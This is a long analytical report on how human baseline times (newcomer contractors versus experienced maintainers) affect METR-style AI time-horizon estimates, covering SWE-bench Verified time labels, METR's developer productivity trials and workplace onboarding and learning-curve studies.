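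But a horizon is only useful if the human times behind it predict what AI systems can do, and in the experiment maintainers took about as long on issue 11 as on two issues that the better systems could often solve. A suite built on maintainers' times might give horizons in the right units but with much more scatter around the curve. It would also be expensive, because METR would have to find several people who knew each codebase well, or pay contractors to spend weeks learning it. The critique is right that an employer cares about the hours of its current staff, but that doesn't make those hours the best scale of difficulty for AI. The experiment's four issues are too few to settle whether any single worker's time could serve both purposes.

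The case for including more context is stronger than the case for changing the baseliners. Real issues, with their abbreviations and unstated assumptions, revealed a weakness in the AI systems that isolated tasks might have missed. METR could use more tasks of this kind and keep timing newcomers.

### No larger repetition

Neither METR nor anyone else appears to have repeated the comparison with more issues or with AI systems from 2026. METR's list of research notes and its *Updates*, which both run to November 2026, include no repeat of it.

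The nearest follow-up is METR's *Research Update* (2025), which tested AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. It compared automatic tests with manual review, so it is more about grading AI work than about how fast different people work. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was, because of gaps in its tests, poor formatting or low general quality. METR warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the sample was small.

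That study addressed an objection that also applies to the earlier experiment. Insiders may leave out of an issue something they settled by email or chat. If they do, an outsider's failure to fix it is weak evidence of low ability. METR considered this for the 18 tasks and was confident that agents could solve them without extra context. Kwa and colleagues describe no such check for the internal issues, where private discussion seems more likely. However, contractors produced mergeable solutions to three of the four issues they attempted, so those three must have contained enough information for an outsider with access to the code. The exception was issue 8, which had a one-sentence description. The contractor's low grade and the AI systems' zeros on that issue may be partly due to how it was written.

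Running current AI systems on the same issues would no longer show whose times predict success better. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 99% chance of success on a 5-minute task and 85% on a 93-minute one, and a few runs on a handful of issues couldn't distinguish the two. If an issue took a maintainer two hours and a contractor 24, the formula would give 83% for the maintainer's time and 35% for the contractor's, which would be easier to tell apart. Such an issue would also test whether contractors still take 12 times as long as maintainers on work of that length. At the contractor rates that Witkin reports, each contractor's attempt would cost $1,200 to $2,400 before bonuses.

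## SWE-bench Verified: estimated times for familiar engineers against contractors' measured times

On METR's own code, the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times was smaller for a 20-minute issue than for the 5-minute ones. METR found that the gap also narrowed for longer tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark whose tasks vary more in length. This evidence is weaker in one way, because developers estimated the familiar engineers' times instead of measuring them. But METR also calculated how fast AI time horizons grew on this benchmark, so the two kinds of time can be linked to the measured pace of progress.

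### Where the time labels came from

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. Nearly half the issues come from the web framework Django. An AI system gets the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 issues from an older benchmark, mainly to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each issue.

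Annotators estimated how long each fix would take, choosing from four ranges. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The estimate covered understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code.

This imaginary engineer falls between a newcomer and an incumbent. A few hours of familiarity with the codebase is more than METR's contractors usually have, but much less than a maintainer builds up over years. Kwa and colleagues at one point describe the labels as "high-context maintainer time", which implies more familiarity than the instructions specified. Real maintainers might therefore be faster than the labels suggest.

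On the other hand, the developers had studied the actual fix and its tests before estimating times. One Django issue reports that usernames can end in a stray line break, and the fix only changes the end of a search pattern. Anyone who has just seen that fix could easily underestimate how long it takes to find. OpenAI notes that the labels are for an engineer who can work out the solution, and expects a typical engineer to fail on some issues.

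Annotators can agree closely on such estimates and still be wrong. In *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark whose issues include images, three annotators labelled 100 tasks with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they had all seen the solutions too, so they may have shared a bias.

The time labels at least order the tasks sensibly. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that the original fixes changed more lines of code for tasks with longer estimated times.

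| Label | Share of tasks | Average lines changed | Time METR assumed | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 | 30 minutes | – |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (2 tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 0.6% | – | 480 minutes | – |

### METR's check on six tasks

To calculate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues needed a single time for each label, so they took the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. They used 1 minute as the lower end of the shortest range and 16 hours as the upper end of the longest. They then had contractors attempt six of the tasks.

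Four of these tasks, chosen at random, had labels of under 15 minutes. They took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one contractor finished within the range. The geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, about 8 times the assumed 3.9. The other two had labels of 1 to 4 hours and took between two and three hours each. Their average of 131.6 minutes was only 10% more than the assumed 120.

Between these two ranges, the assumed time grows 31-fold and the amount of changed code tenfold, but the contractors' time only fourfold.

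### How a narrowing gap speeds up the trend

A constant ratio would leave the doubling time alone, but one that shrinks with task length changes it. To see by how much, let s be the familiar engineer's time in minutes and t the newcomer's, and suppose they follow a power law:

t = c · s^a

The two measured points give

a = log(131.6 / 32.9) / log(120 / 3.9) ≈ 0.40

and c is about 19. The ratio t/s then falls from 8.4 for a 3.9-minute task to 2.5 for a 30-minute task and 1.1 for a two-hour one.

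Now let H be an AI system's horizon in newcomer time and S its horizon in familiar-engineer time. If both describe the same tasks, H = c · S^a, and therefore

log₂ S = (log₂ H − log₂ c) / a

Each time H doubles, log₂ H rises by 1 and log₂ S rises by 1/a, or about 2.5. S therefore doubles about two and a half times while H doubles once, so its doubling time is a times H's.

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 AI systems on METR's own tasks, whose lengths mostly come from contractors' times. The power law predicts a doubling time of 0.40 × 143, or about 58 days, in familiar-engineer time. They found about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, using the labels. Over a year, horizons would grow about 6-fold with a doubling time of 143 days, 37-fold with 70 and nearly 80-fold with 58.

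Kwa and colleagues suggest the same cause without the algebra. If the labels are too short for easy tasks, the weaker systems, which mostly solve easy tasks, get horizons that are too short, and the improvement in later systems looks larger than it was. The horizons of the six systems they compared fit this explanation. The last column of the table uses the power law to convert the SWE-bench Verified horizons to newcomer time.

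| AI system | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio | SWE-bench horizon in newcomer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.83 | 7.8 | 18 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.18 | 7.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 60 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 | 93 |

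A power law fitted to the two sets of horizons, without the contractors' times, has an exponent of about 0.44. This is close to 0.40, but it isn't independent evidence for the 70-day figure, because both use the same SWE-bench Verified horizons.

The level of the horizons fits less well, since after conversion they are two to four times as long as the horizons on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench Verified was apparently easier for the systems than METR's tasks of the same newcomer length, perhaps because its issues are clearly written and come from famous repositories that were in the systems' training data. This would also explain o1's ratio of 0.8. The gap between contractors and familiar engineers can't explain that ratio, because the power law gives 1.8 for a 51-minute task.

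### How much weight the derivation can bear

The exponent depends on very few timings. Times for the four short tasks varied so much that a 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 6 minutes to 3 hours. Even if everything else were exact, the exponent could be anywhere from slightly below 0 to 0.9, and the predicted doubling time could be as long as 129 days. Leaving out the 8-minute task changes the prediction from 58 days to 38, and leaving out the 84-minute one changes it to 71. Brand and Denain also considered the sample too small for strong conclusions. Thirty short tasks with the same spread would narrow the average to within a factor of about 1.5.

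METR's choice of 1 minute as the lower end of the shortest range matters almost as much. Few people could read an issue, find the fault and write a fix in a minute, so 5 minutes might be more realistic. The assumed time for tasks in this range would then be 8.7 minutes instead of 3.9, and contractors' times would be about 4 times the assumed time instead of 8. The exponent would rise to 0.53 and the predicted doubling time to 75 days. This prediction can't be compared directly with the observed 70 days, which also depends on the 3.9-minute assumption. Longer times for the easiest tasks would raise the weaker systems' horizons most and so lengthen the observed doubling time. With the 5-minute limit, there are also too few timings to rule out an exponent of 1, which would mean a constant ratio between contractors' times and the estimates.

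The ratio of measured to estimated time also reflects errors in the estimates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of context either. As with METR's own estimated lengths, overestimated tasks tend to fall in the longest ranges and underestimated ones in the shortest. Even engineers who knew the code would therefore tend to take longer than the shortest estimates and less time than the longest. The ratio would fall as estimated length increased even if context made no difference. Separating the two effects would require timing familiar engineers on the same tasks.

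In a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written fixes, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories review solutions to 95 of its tasks. For each solution, it asked how long they would need to write a proper one from scratch. The published results don't include their answers. Although these are estimates rather than measured times, comparing them with SWE-bench Verified's time labels would show whether a few hours of familiarity with a codebase is a fair substitute for years.

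The power law also fails on long tasks, because beyond about 140 minutes it implies that newcomers are faster than engineers who know the code. For example, it predicts that a task that takes a familiar engineer eight hours would take a newcomer less than four. The curve must bend upwards at some point, and METR's timings stop just before it does.

A fixed delay would be a more sensible model. If a newcomer needs 20 extra minutes on any task to find their way around, the 3.9-minute task would take 24 minutes and the two-hour task 140, which is about as good a fit as six tasks can support. Like the reading time on METR's short tasks, this delay would distort the scale for short tasks but hardly at all for long ones.

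If the power law still held, horizons would double two and a half times as fast in familiar-engineer time as in newcomer time. If newcomers instead need a fixed extra 20 minutes, the distortion mattered when horizons were a few minutes long but has nearly disappeared now that they are many hours long. A fixed extra time is more plausible than a power law that implies newcomers are faster on long enough tasks, but 20 minutes is probably too little for a long task that involves many parts of the code. The power law's exponent of 0.40 shouldn't be used to correct today's doubling times.

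### Other reasons for the 70-day figure

Training data, as well as the labels, may explain why horizons grew faster on SWE-bench Verified. The issues and their fixes are public, and if later systems had seen more of the fixes in training, their scores would have risen faster than their ability. This would explain part of the difference between 143 and 70 days regardless of whose time the labels represent, and a smaller distortion in the labels would be enough to explain the rest.

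The horizon estimates are also fragile. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 have horizons of about one minute, below the shortest time that METR assigned to any task, so these are extrapolations. When METR used the labels again in March 2026, it estimated a horizon of 39 minutes for GPT-5, shorter than the 51 minutes it had originally estimated for the much older o1. The two calculations used different agent software, samples of tasks and weightings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if such changes can put o1 above GPT-5, the method is a poor basis for estimating precise growth rates.

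METR also warned that the narrow range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified makes growth rates on the benchmark unreliable, and it trusted only the difference in level between two ways of grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when automatic tests decided success, but only 8 minutes when maintainers did. The choice of grader can therefore matter as much as the choice of whose times to use. METR's July 2025 comparison of domains had also found that estimated trends were fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths, so the problem isn't unique to SWE-bench Verified.

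### The benchmark in 2026

All six systems in the original comparison are now obsolete, and the benchmark can no longer separate the best current ones. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, taken from Anthropic's documents. Only three of the 500 tasks are labeled as taking more than four hours. When a system solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the labels can't be used to estimate a meaningful time horizon for it.

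OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions or check for things the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

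The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet a system that scores 95.5% must have passed most of them. Either the newer systems have learned or can guess the hidden requirements, or the reviewers were too strict. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

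Developers have largely moved on from SWE-bench Verified to other tests. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, compares eight models on five benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified isn't among them. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without published audits, and uses the benchmark's retirement as its main example.

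Researchers still use the benchmark to study task difficulty. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) define a task's difficulty as the share of AI agents that fail it, without using human time. They found that earlier and later agents ranked the 500 tasks very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. This ranking would be a good standard for comparing the two kinds of human time, but only six of the tasks have published times from contractors, and none has a measured time from an engineer who knew the code.

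## Experienced maintainers timed on their own repositories

The comparisons so far rely on a handful of timed maintainers or on estimates. METR has timed many more maintainers, but for a different purpose. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools make experienced developers faster. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in code they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

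The 110 tasks that developers did without AI provide incumbent times for real work. These times can't give a context ratio because no newcomer attempted the same tasks, but they show how well incumbents can predict their own speed. METR had trouble repeating the trial because many experienced developers no longer want to work without AI, which is a problem for baselines of every kind.

### How METR chose and timed the tasks

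The developers worked on large, mature repositories, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed issues they already wanted to resolve. METR asked for issues of at most two hours and had developers split up longer ones where possible. One developer described the result as normal work "sampled from the small end". The times are therefore a poor measure of how long typical work in these projects takes. Developers also dropped 24 issues on purpose, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard, which probably removed some of the longest times.

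Before the coin flip, developers forecast how long each issue would take them with AI and without it. They then worked on the issues in any order they liked for $150 an hour. Unlike METR's contractors, they got no bonus for speed. For each issue they reported the time they had actively worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for afterwards. Most of these times therefore cover all the work needed to get a change accepted, but not the days spent waiting for a review.

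The self-reported times are fairly reliable. On issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' reports. METR also found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings, too few to affect the result much.

To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted

log T = α + β · A + δ · log F + error

where T is the actual time, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to have somewhat longer forecasts, and the formula corrects for that.

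### Forecasts against actual times

The issues took 2.0 hours on average. Those done with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, which implies averages of about 100 minutes without AI and 135 minutes with it.

| Average time in minutes | AI forbidden (110 issues) | AI allowed (136 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without AI | 106 | 116 |
| Forecast with AI | 82 | 87 |
| Actual, from the calculation above | about 100 | about 135 |

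The developers were nearly right about their unaided times, but the issues on which they could use AI took about 55% longer than they had forecast. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their times by 20%.

The forecasts were much less accurate for individual issues. Forecast and actual times without AI had a correlation of 0.59, so the forecasts explain only about a third of the variation. An average over many tasks may still be reliable. These developers were also predicting work that they had chosen and often defined themselves, at a time when they still did plenty of it without AI.

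### Familiarity and the effect of AI

Developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them more on familiar types of task and on issues they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. They collected the ratings for only the second half of the issues, and the sample is too small for firm comparisons between subgroups.

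The developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Someone with years in a repository can still be new to part of the work. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who alone maintained a very specialised part of a codebase, saw no way for an AI agent to do better there.

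Suppose that instructing an AI system and correcting its work takes 30 minutes, whoever does it. Using AI would save 50 minutes for a newcomer who needs 80 minutes unaided, but it would add 10 minutes for an experienced maintainer who needs only 20. Familiarity with the repository might therefore matter because it can explain why AI could save the maintainers little time. It can't alone explain why they ended up slower, since the trial allowed them to work without AI. They must also have misjudged when to use it, as their forecasts suggest they did.

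Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The other three, besides familiarity and over-optimism, were the size and complexity of the repositories, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI systems lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor to the repository.

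The slowdown surprised people partly because of the models' time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the issues took about that long. If a newcomer would have needed several hours for them, the horizon was much weaker evidence that the model could do them than it seemed. In a talk about this puzzle, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) includes the maintainers' speed among several explanations. AI output may have to be right 95–99% of the time before a developer can accept it without careful checking. The developers' AI tools may also have got worse results from the models than METR's own agents do. And handing over one part of a job can slow the next part if the developer then has to work out how the AI did it.

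A horizon also describes an AI system working alone, while the trial measured people working with one. Their results could conflict even if the same workers had supplied both sets of times. So the 19% can't be converted into a context ratio, and experienced workers' speed remains a plausible partial explanation for the conflict.

### An agent on issues from the same repositories

In August 2025, METR tested AI agents on 18 open-source tasks from two of the trial's repositories, 15 of them from the JavaScript library stdlib. This follow-up comes closer to testing the horizon itself, because an AI agent worked alone on issues with known maintainer times. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

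With a one-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the horizon formula predicts a 44% AI success rate from the maintainers' unadjusted times. Multiplying those times by 12, the average ratio on METR's own code, lowers the prediction to 8%, well below the range METR observed. The observed rate of 38% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4, and the bottom of the range to a ratio of about 4. The maintainers' times therefore predicted AI success on these issues quite well without a large correction.

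METR concluded that the core of these issues was no harder for AI than METR's own tasks of about an hour. In a footnote, it added that one might even expect the issues to be easier, because maintainers rather than contractors supplied the times. This seems backwards. If context makes maintainers faster, an issue that takes a maintainer an hour involves more work than one that takes a contractor an hour, and should be harder for AI.

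The ratio might be low here because the instructions already contained much of a maintainer's context. METR chose issues with thorough tests, which tend to be clearly defined. Many were requests for a small function and linked to a similar one already in the library. In one issue from the other repository, a comment specified where in the code to make the change and which file its tests belonged in.

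The comparison also credits the agent with work it didn't do. The maintainers' 1.3 hours included time spent on tests, documentation and formatting, but the automatic score measured only whether the code worked. If writing the working code took half of that time, the observed success rate would correspond to a ratio of 2.7, and the bottom of the range to about 8. None of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge, and even the four that passed the automatic tests lacked adequate tests of their own.

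METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring an agent's solution up to standard, or 26 minutes if the solution had passed the tests. The 26 minutes are a third of the maintainers' average time, although the issues on which the agent passed the tests may have been shorter than average. The original developers didn't make these estimates, so maintainers might be faster. Even so, comparing a time horizon with an experienced worker's time can mislead because the two cover different amounts of work, whoever did it.

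### The second experiment

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer AI tools. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results are an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

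| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI, though the wording in METR (2026), "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread. The returning developers' result changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup, although the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats it as essentially unchanged. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms the change, saying that the new data suggest a material acceleration. However, neither interval rules out zero.

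METR distrusts these numbers mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

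These problems probably hide some of the benefit of AI. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, calculated an overall time saving of 6% from METR's data, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The overall saving rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the biggest beneficiaries in the data. TFD offers this as a rough exercise, since nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

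### Losing the unaided baseline

The missing tasks are as serious a problem for baselines as for the estimate of AI's effect. If developers hold back jobs that would take 20 hours without AI, there is no record of how long those jobs take an experienced maintainer. The remaining times may be accurate, but they understate how long the work takes.

If developers also lose the habit of working without AI, even the times that METR can still measure will be too long. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility about the first trial. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of the AI code editor Cursor worked faster with AI, but weaker unaided skills could have contributed to the difference. Among returning developers in the second trial, the ratio of aided to unaided time was 0.82, down from 1.19 for the whole group in the first. Better tools could explain the drop, but so could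 unaided work that had become 45% slower. Better tools seem more likely to be the main cause, because AI tools improved a great deal during 2025.

The LessWrong post *Cyborg evals* goes further and argues that timing unaided software engineers is now mostly impossible, because almost all of them depend on AI. Its illustrative example is a task that took a person 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 today. No measurement supports a slowdown that large. But if METR's times for new long tasks were 2.5 times too long, the horizons of the latest systems could be too long by a similar factor. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is nearly five months of apparent progress.

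The context ratio would be distorted if its two times came from different years. Suppose a newcomer took 80 minutes in 2024 and an incumbent took 20, for a ratio of 4. If the incumbent was instead timed in 2026, after losing as much speed as the post imagines, the incumbent would take 50 minutes and the ratio would appear to be 1.6. If both had slowed by the same proportion, timing both in 2026 would still give a ratio of 4.

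METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI. It might also assign fixed tasks, so that developers can't withhold any. To measure experienced workers' times, METR would have to take those tasks from each developer's own repository, since otherwise it would be timing newcomers again. Either approach gets more expensive as working without AI takes more effort. METR (2026) mentions this expense in a report on a survey of 349 technical workers.

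The alternative is to estimate the unaided time. Epoch AI had language models judge how long an engineer would have needed without AI, and warns that the estimates are noisy. They also depend on whether that engineer already knows the code. Workers can also give their own estimates. The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. In the first trial, developers predicted their unaided times well but their times with AI badly. That could now reverse, because people who use AI every day see how long their work takes with it and have to guess how long it would take without it.

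### A pre-AI time or a current one

An incumbent's time for a task can be one from before AI or one measured now, with whatever AI the worker normally uses.

A pre-AI time has the advantage of staying fixed. METR's horizons are also in hours of unaided human work, so the two are in the same units after correcting for context. Researchers already use fixed baselines for output. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. This comparison didn't require anyone to give up AI, but Kwa has to assume that a line of code is still worth as much as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

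Pre-AI times will also cover less and less of what people do, because many new tasks will be ones that only AI has made quick enough to be worth doing. According to *Cyborg evals*, the compiler specialist Paul Biggar used Claude Code to build a compiler in one to two weeks, and says it would have taken at least two years unaided. Nobody timed that work without AI, and perhaps nobody would have attempted it.

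Current times are easier to collect and are what an employer pays for today. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also avoids the need for unaided volunteers, by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. It found that AI agents raised coding productivity but that code review became a bottleneck. However, this method measures changes in a firm's work, not how long a particular task takes.

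Current times are a flawed measure of AI progress because they change whenever AI does. If newcomers take k times as long as unaided incumbents, and AI makes incumbents u times faster, a horizon of H newcomer hours corresponds to H/k hours of an incumbent's unaided work but only H/(k·u) hours of their work with AI. When H is 16, k is 4 and u is 2, that is 4 unaided hours or 2 current hours. If H then doubles to 32 while u rises to 3, the horizon doubles to 8 unaided hours but grows by only a third in current hours, to about 2.7, because AI has also made the incumbent faster.

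A single value of u also cannot correct every task. Of two jobs that would each take 20 hours by hand, one might take 2 hours with AI and the other 18. Pre-AI times, where they exist, are therefore better for estimating what AI can do alone, while current times are better for estimating how much labour an employer could still save. Either way, durations that workers report in 2026 need a label showing whether they include AI use, because mistaking an aided time for an unaided one makes the task look easier for AI than it is.

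## How fast newcomers catch up in software teams and other jobs

On METR's own code, contractors took about 12 times as long as maintainers, but one group was new to the code and the other knew it very well. Most workers fall somewhere in between, and workplace studies show how quickly newcomers catch up. Nearly all of these studies predate AI assistants, so they measure people working without AI help. They compare output per hour, day or month, and none timed newcomers and experienced workers on the same tasks, as METR did. Outside software, the gaps they found are mostly smaller than a factor of two. New hires in software also seem to catch up quickly, but they tend to get easier work, so the gap on any one task could be much larger than their output suggests.

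### New hires at Microsoft

*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta et al., 2015) studied several thousand developers in eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Bing. New hires made up 14% to 49% of the developers in each group. Some had just graduated, while others, like METR's contractors, had worked elsewhere for years.

The study measured how long new hires took to make their first check-in (a change added to the main version of the code) and to reach the average output of existing employees. It measured output by the number of check-ins, lines changed or files changed. The researchers withheld the exact times for confidentiality but describe the whole transition as taking weeks or months. In a 2017 follow-up, Rastogi and colleagues reported that it took several weeks in many cases.

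The wait for a first check-in varied widely, with the median new hire taking only 4–10% as long as the slowest one. Much of the delay had little to do with working speed. The researchers also surveyed developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months and got 411 complete replies. About two-thirds said that poor documentation had lengthened the time to a first check-in, and getting access and permissions also slowed people down. METR's contractors start with a working set-up, so they avoid the delays over access and permissions but not those from poor documentation.

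If new hires match the average within weeks or months, a tenfold gap seems unlikely to last long. But the comparison makes catching up look easier than it is, mainly because it counts all check-ins equally, whether they took an hour or a week. The existing employees also included transfers from other parts of Microsoft, some of whom may have known the code no better than the new hires did.

### Easier work for newcomers

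Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) found in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* that onboarding at Microsoft consists mostly of engineering tasks such as fixing bugs and adding small features. Managers have good reason to start people this way, but it means newcomers and experienced workers do different work.

Suppose a developer completes n changes a month and spends h hours on them, and that the average change would take an incumbent s hours. With subscripts I for the incumbent and N for the newcomer, n_I = h_I / s_I. The newcomer needs k times as long for each change, so n_N = h_N / (k · s_N). Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

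k = (n_I / n_N) · (s_I / s_N) · (h_N / h_I)

Monthly output gives only the first of these three ratios. In a hypothetical team, incumbents complete 12 changes a month and a new hire completes 8, so the new hire seems only 1.5 times slower. But if the incumbents' changes take them 4 hours on average, and the new hire's changes would take an incumbent 1 hour, k is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

The third ratio can raise or lower k. Incumbents may spend much of their time reviewing other people's work and answering questions. If that leaves them 48 hours a month for their own changes, while the new hire has 77, k rises to nearly 10. If training and missing permissions instead leave the new hire only 24 hours, k falls to 3.

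Newcomers may therefore match the average number of check-ins within several weeks whether they are slightly or much slower than experienced developers on the same task. Counting lines or files changed helps only a little. For example, the METR issue that asked for comments in ten files took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. A company could measure the gap properly by randomly assigning some issues to new hires and long-serving developers and recording the hours each person spends.

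### Knowledge of one system

A developer with ten years of experience may still be new to a particular piece of software. *Learning from Experience in Software Development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007) examined which kinds of experience make developers more productive. It used more than 14 years of records of requests to modify a large telecommunications product, going back to the start of the product's development.

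When a single developer completed a request, experience with the same system raised productivity the most and experience with unrelated systems the least. Experience with related systems mattered more for work done by groups and whole units, probably because a change that needs several people is more likely to affect several systems.

METR's contractors are experienced, but hardly any of their experience is with the code they are working on. On an internal issue, they have mostly experience with unrelated systems, which helped least in this study. They may be even worse off than the study's developers, who were at least learning about unrelated systems at the same company. This supports METR's view that context matters a great deal in software. The study's ranking of types of experience can't confirm a factor of 12, because it doesn't show how many times faster anyone was. It also doesn't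 separate context from repetition, since someone who has changed a system many times has gained both.

In *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects and compared a project to a landscape whose features a newcomer has to get to know. The comparison helps explain why the speed gap between newcomers and experienced workers depends on the task as well as the person. After three months, a new hire may be as fast as anyone in one part of the code and nearly as slow as a contractor everywhere else.

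### Windshields, production work and customer support

Tasks in other occupations are more uniform, so output is easier to compare. Researchers usually plot output as a learning curve, which shows how performance improves with experience. Jovanovic (1995) dates the formal study of these curves to the work of the psychologists Bryan and Harter in 1899.

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) used monthly records from Safelite, then the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. Installers usually drove to the customer and fitted about three windshields a day. The main analysis followed 1,225 new hires for up to 19 months. It compared each worker's earlier and later output, so the results don't depend on weak workers leaving.

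Shaw and Lazear's headline figure is a 53% rise in output over a worker's first year, an average of 62% for workers on hourly pay and 37% for those paid by the windshield. However, in their regression coefficients, these percentages match the amounts by which first-month output fell short of the later level. A 62% shortfall means that output eventually grew by a factor of 2.6, not 1.62. The factor of 2.6 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.3.

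The regression on all the new hires together is more reliable. Workers hired on hourly pay were 42% less productive in their first month than in their second year, so k is about 1.7, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.0. For workers hired on piece rates, k is about 1.5. Most of the gap closed within three months.

These ratios partly reflect learning the trade, because many of the new hires had probably never fitted a windshield professionally. Shaw and Lazear couldn't separate skills that are useful at any glass company from those specific to Safelite. The ratio would presumably be lower for an experienced installer who had just arrived from a competitor.

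However, a first month is much longer than METR's tests. An installer on hourly pay fitted roughly 30 windshields in that month, most of them after some practice. Output rose by 31% in the second month, when the installer had about three times as much experience. If each doubling of experience brings the same percentage gain, the first windshield would take about 1.8 times as long as the first month's average, which would raise k from 1.7 to about 3. This is a rough extrapolation, but even a complete beginner doesn't seem to have been anywhere near ten times slower.

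The same workers were also about 18% more productive once they moved from hourly pay to piece rates, which Shaw and Lazear attribute to effort. METR offers its contractors a bonus for speed, which most salaried employees do not have. Comparing the contractors' times with ordinary working times would therefore make the effect of context look somewhat smaller than it is.

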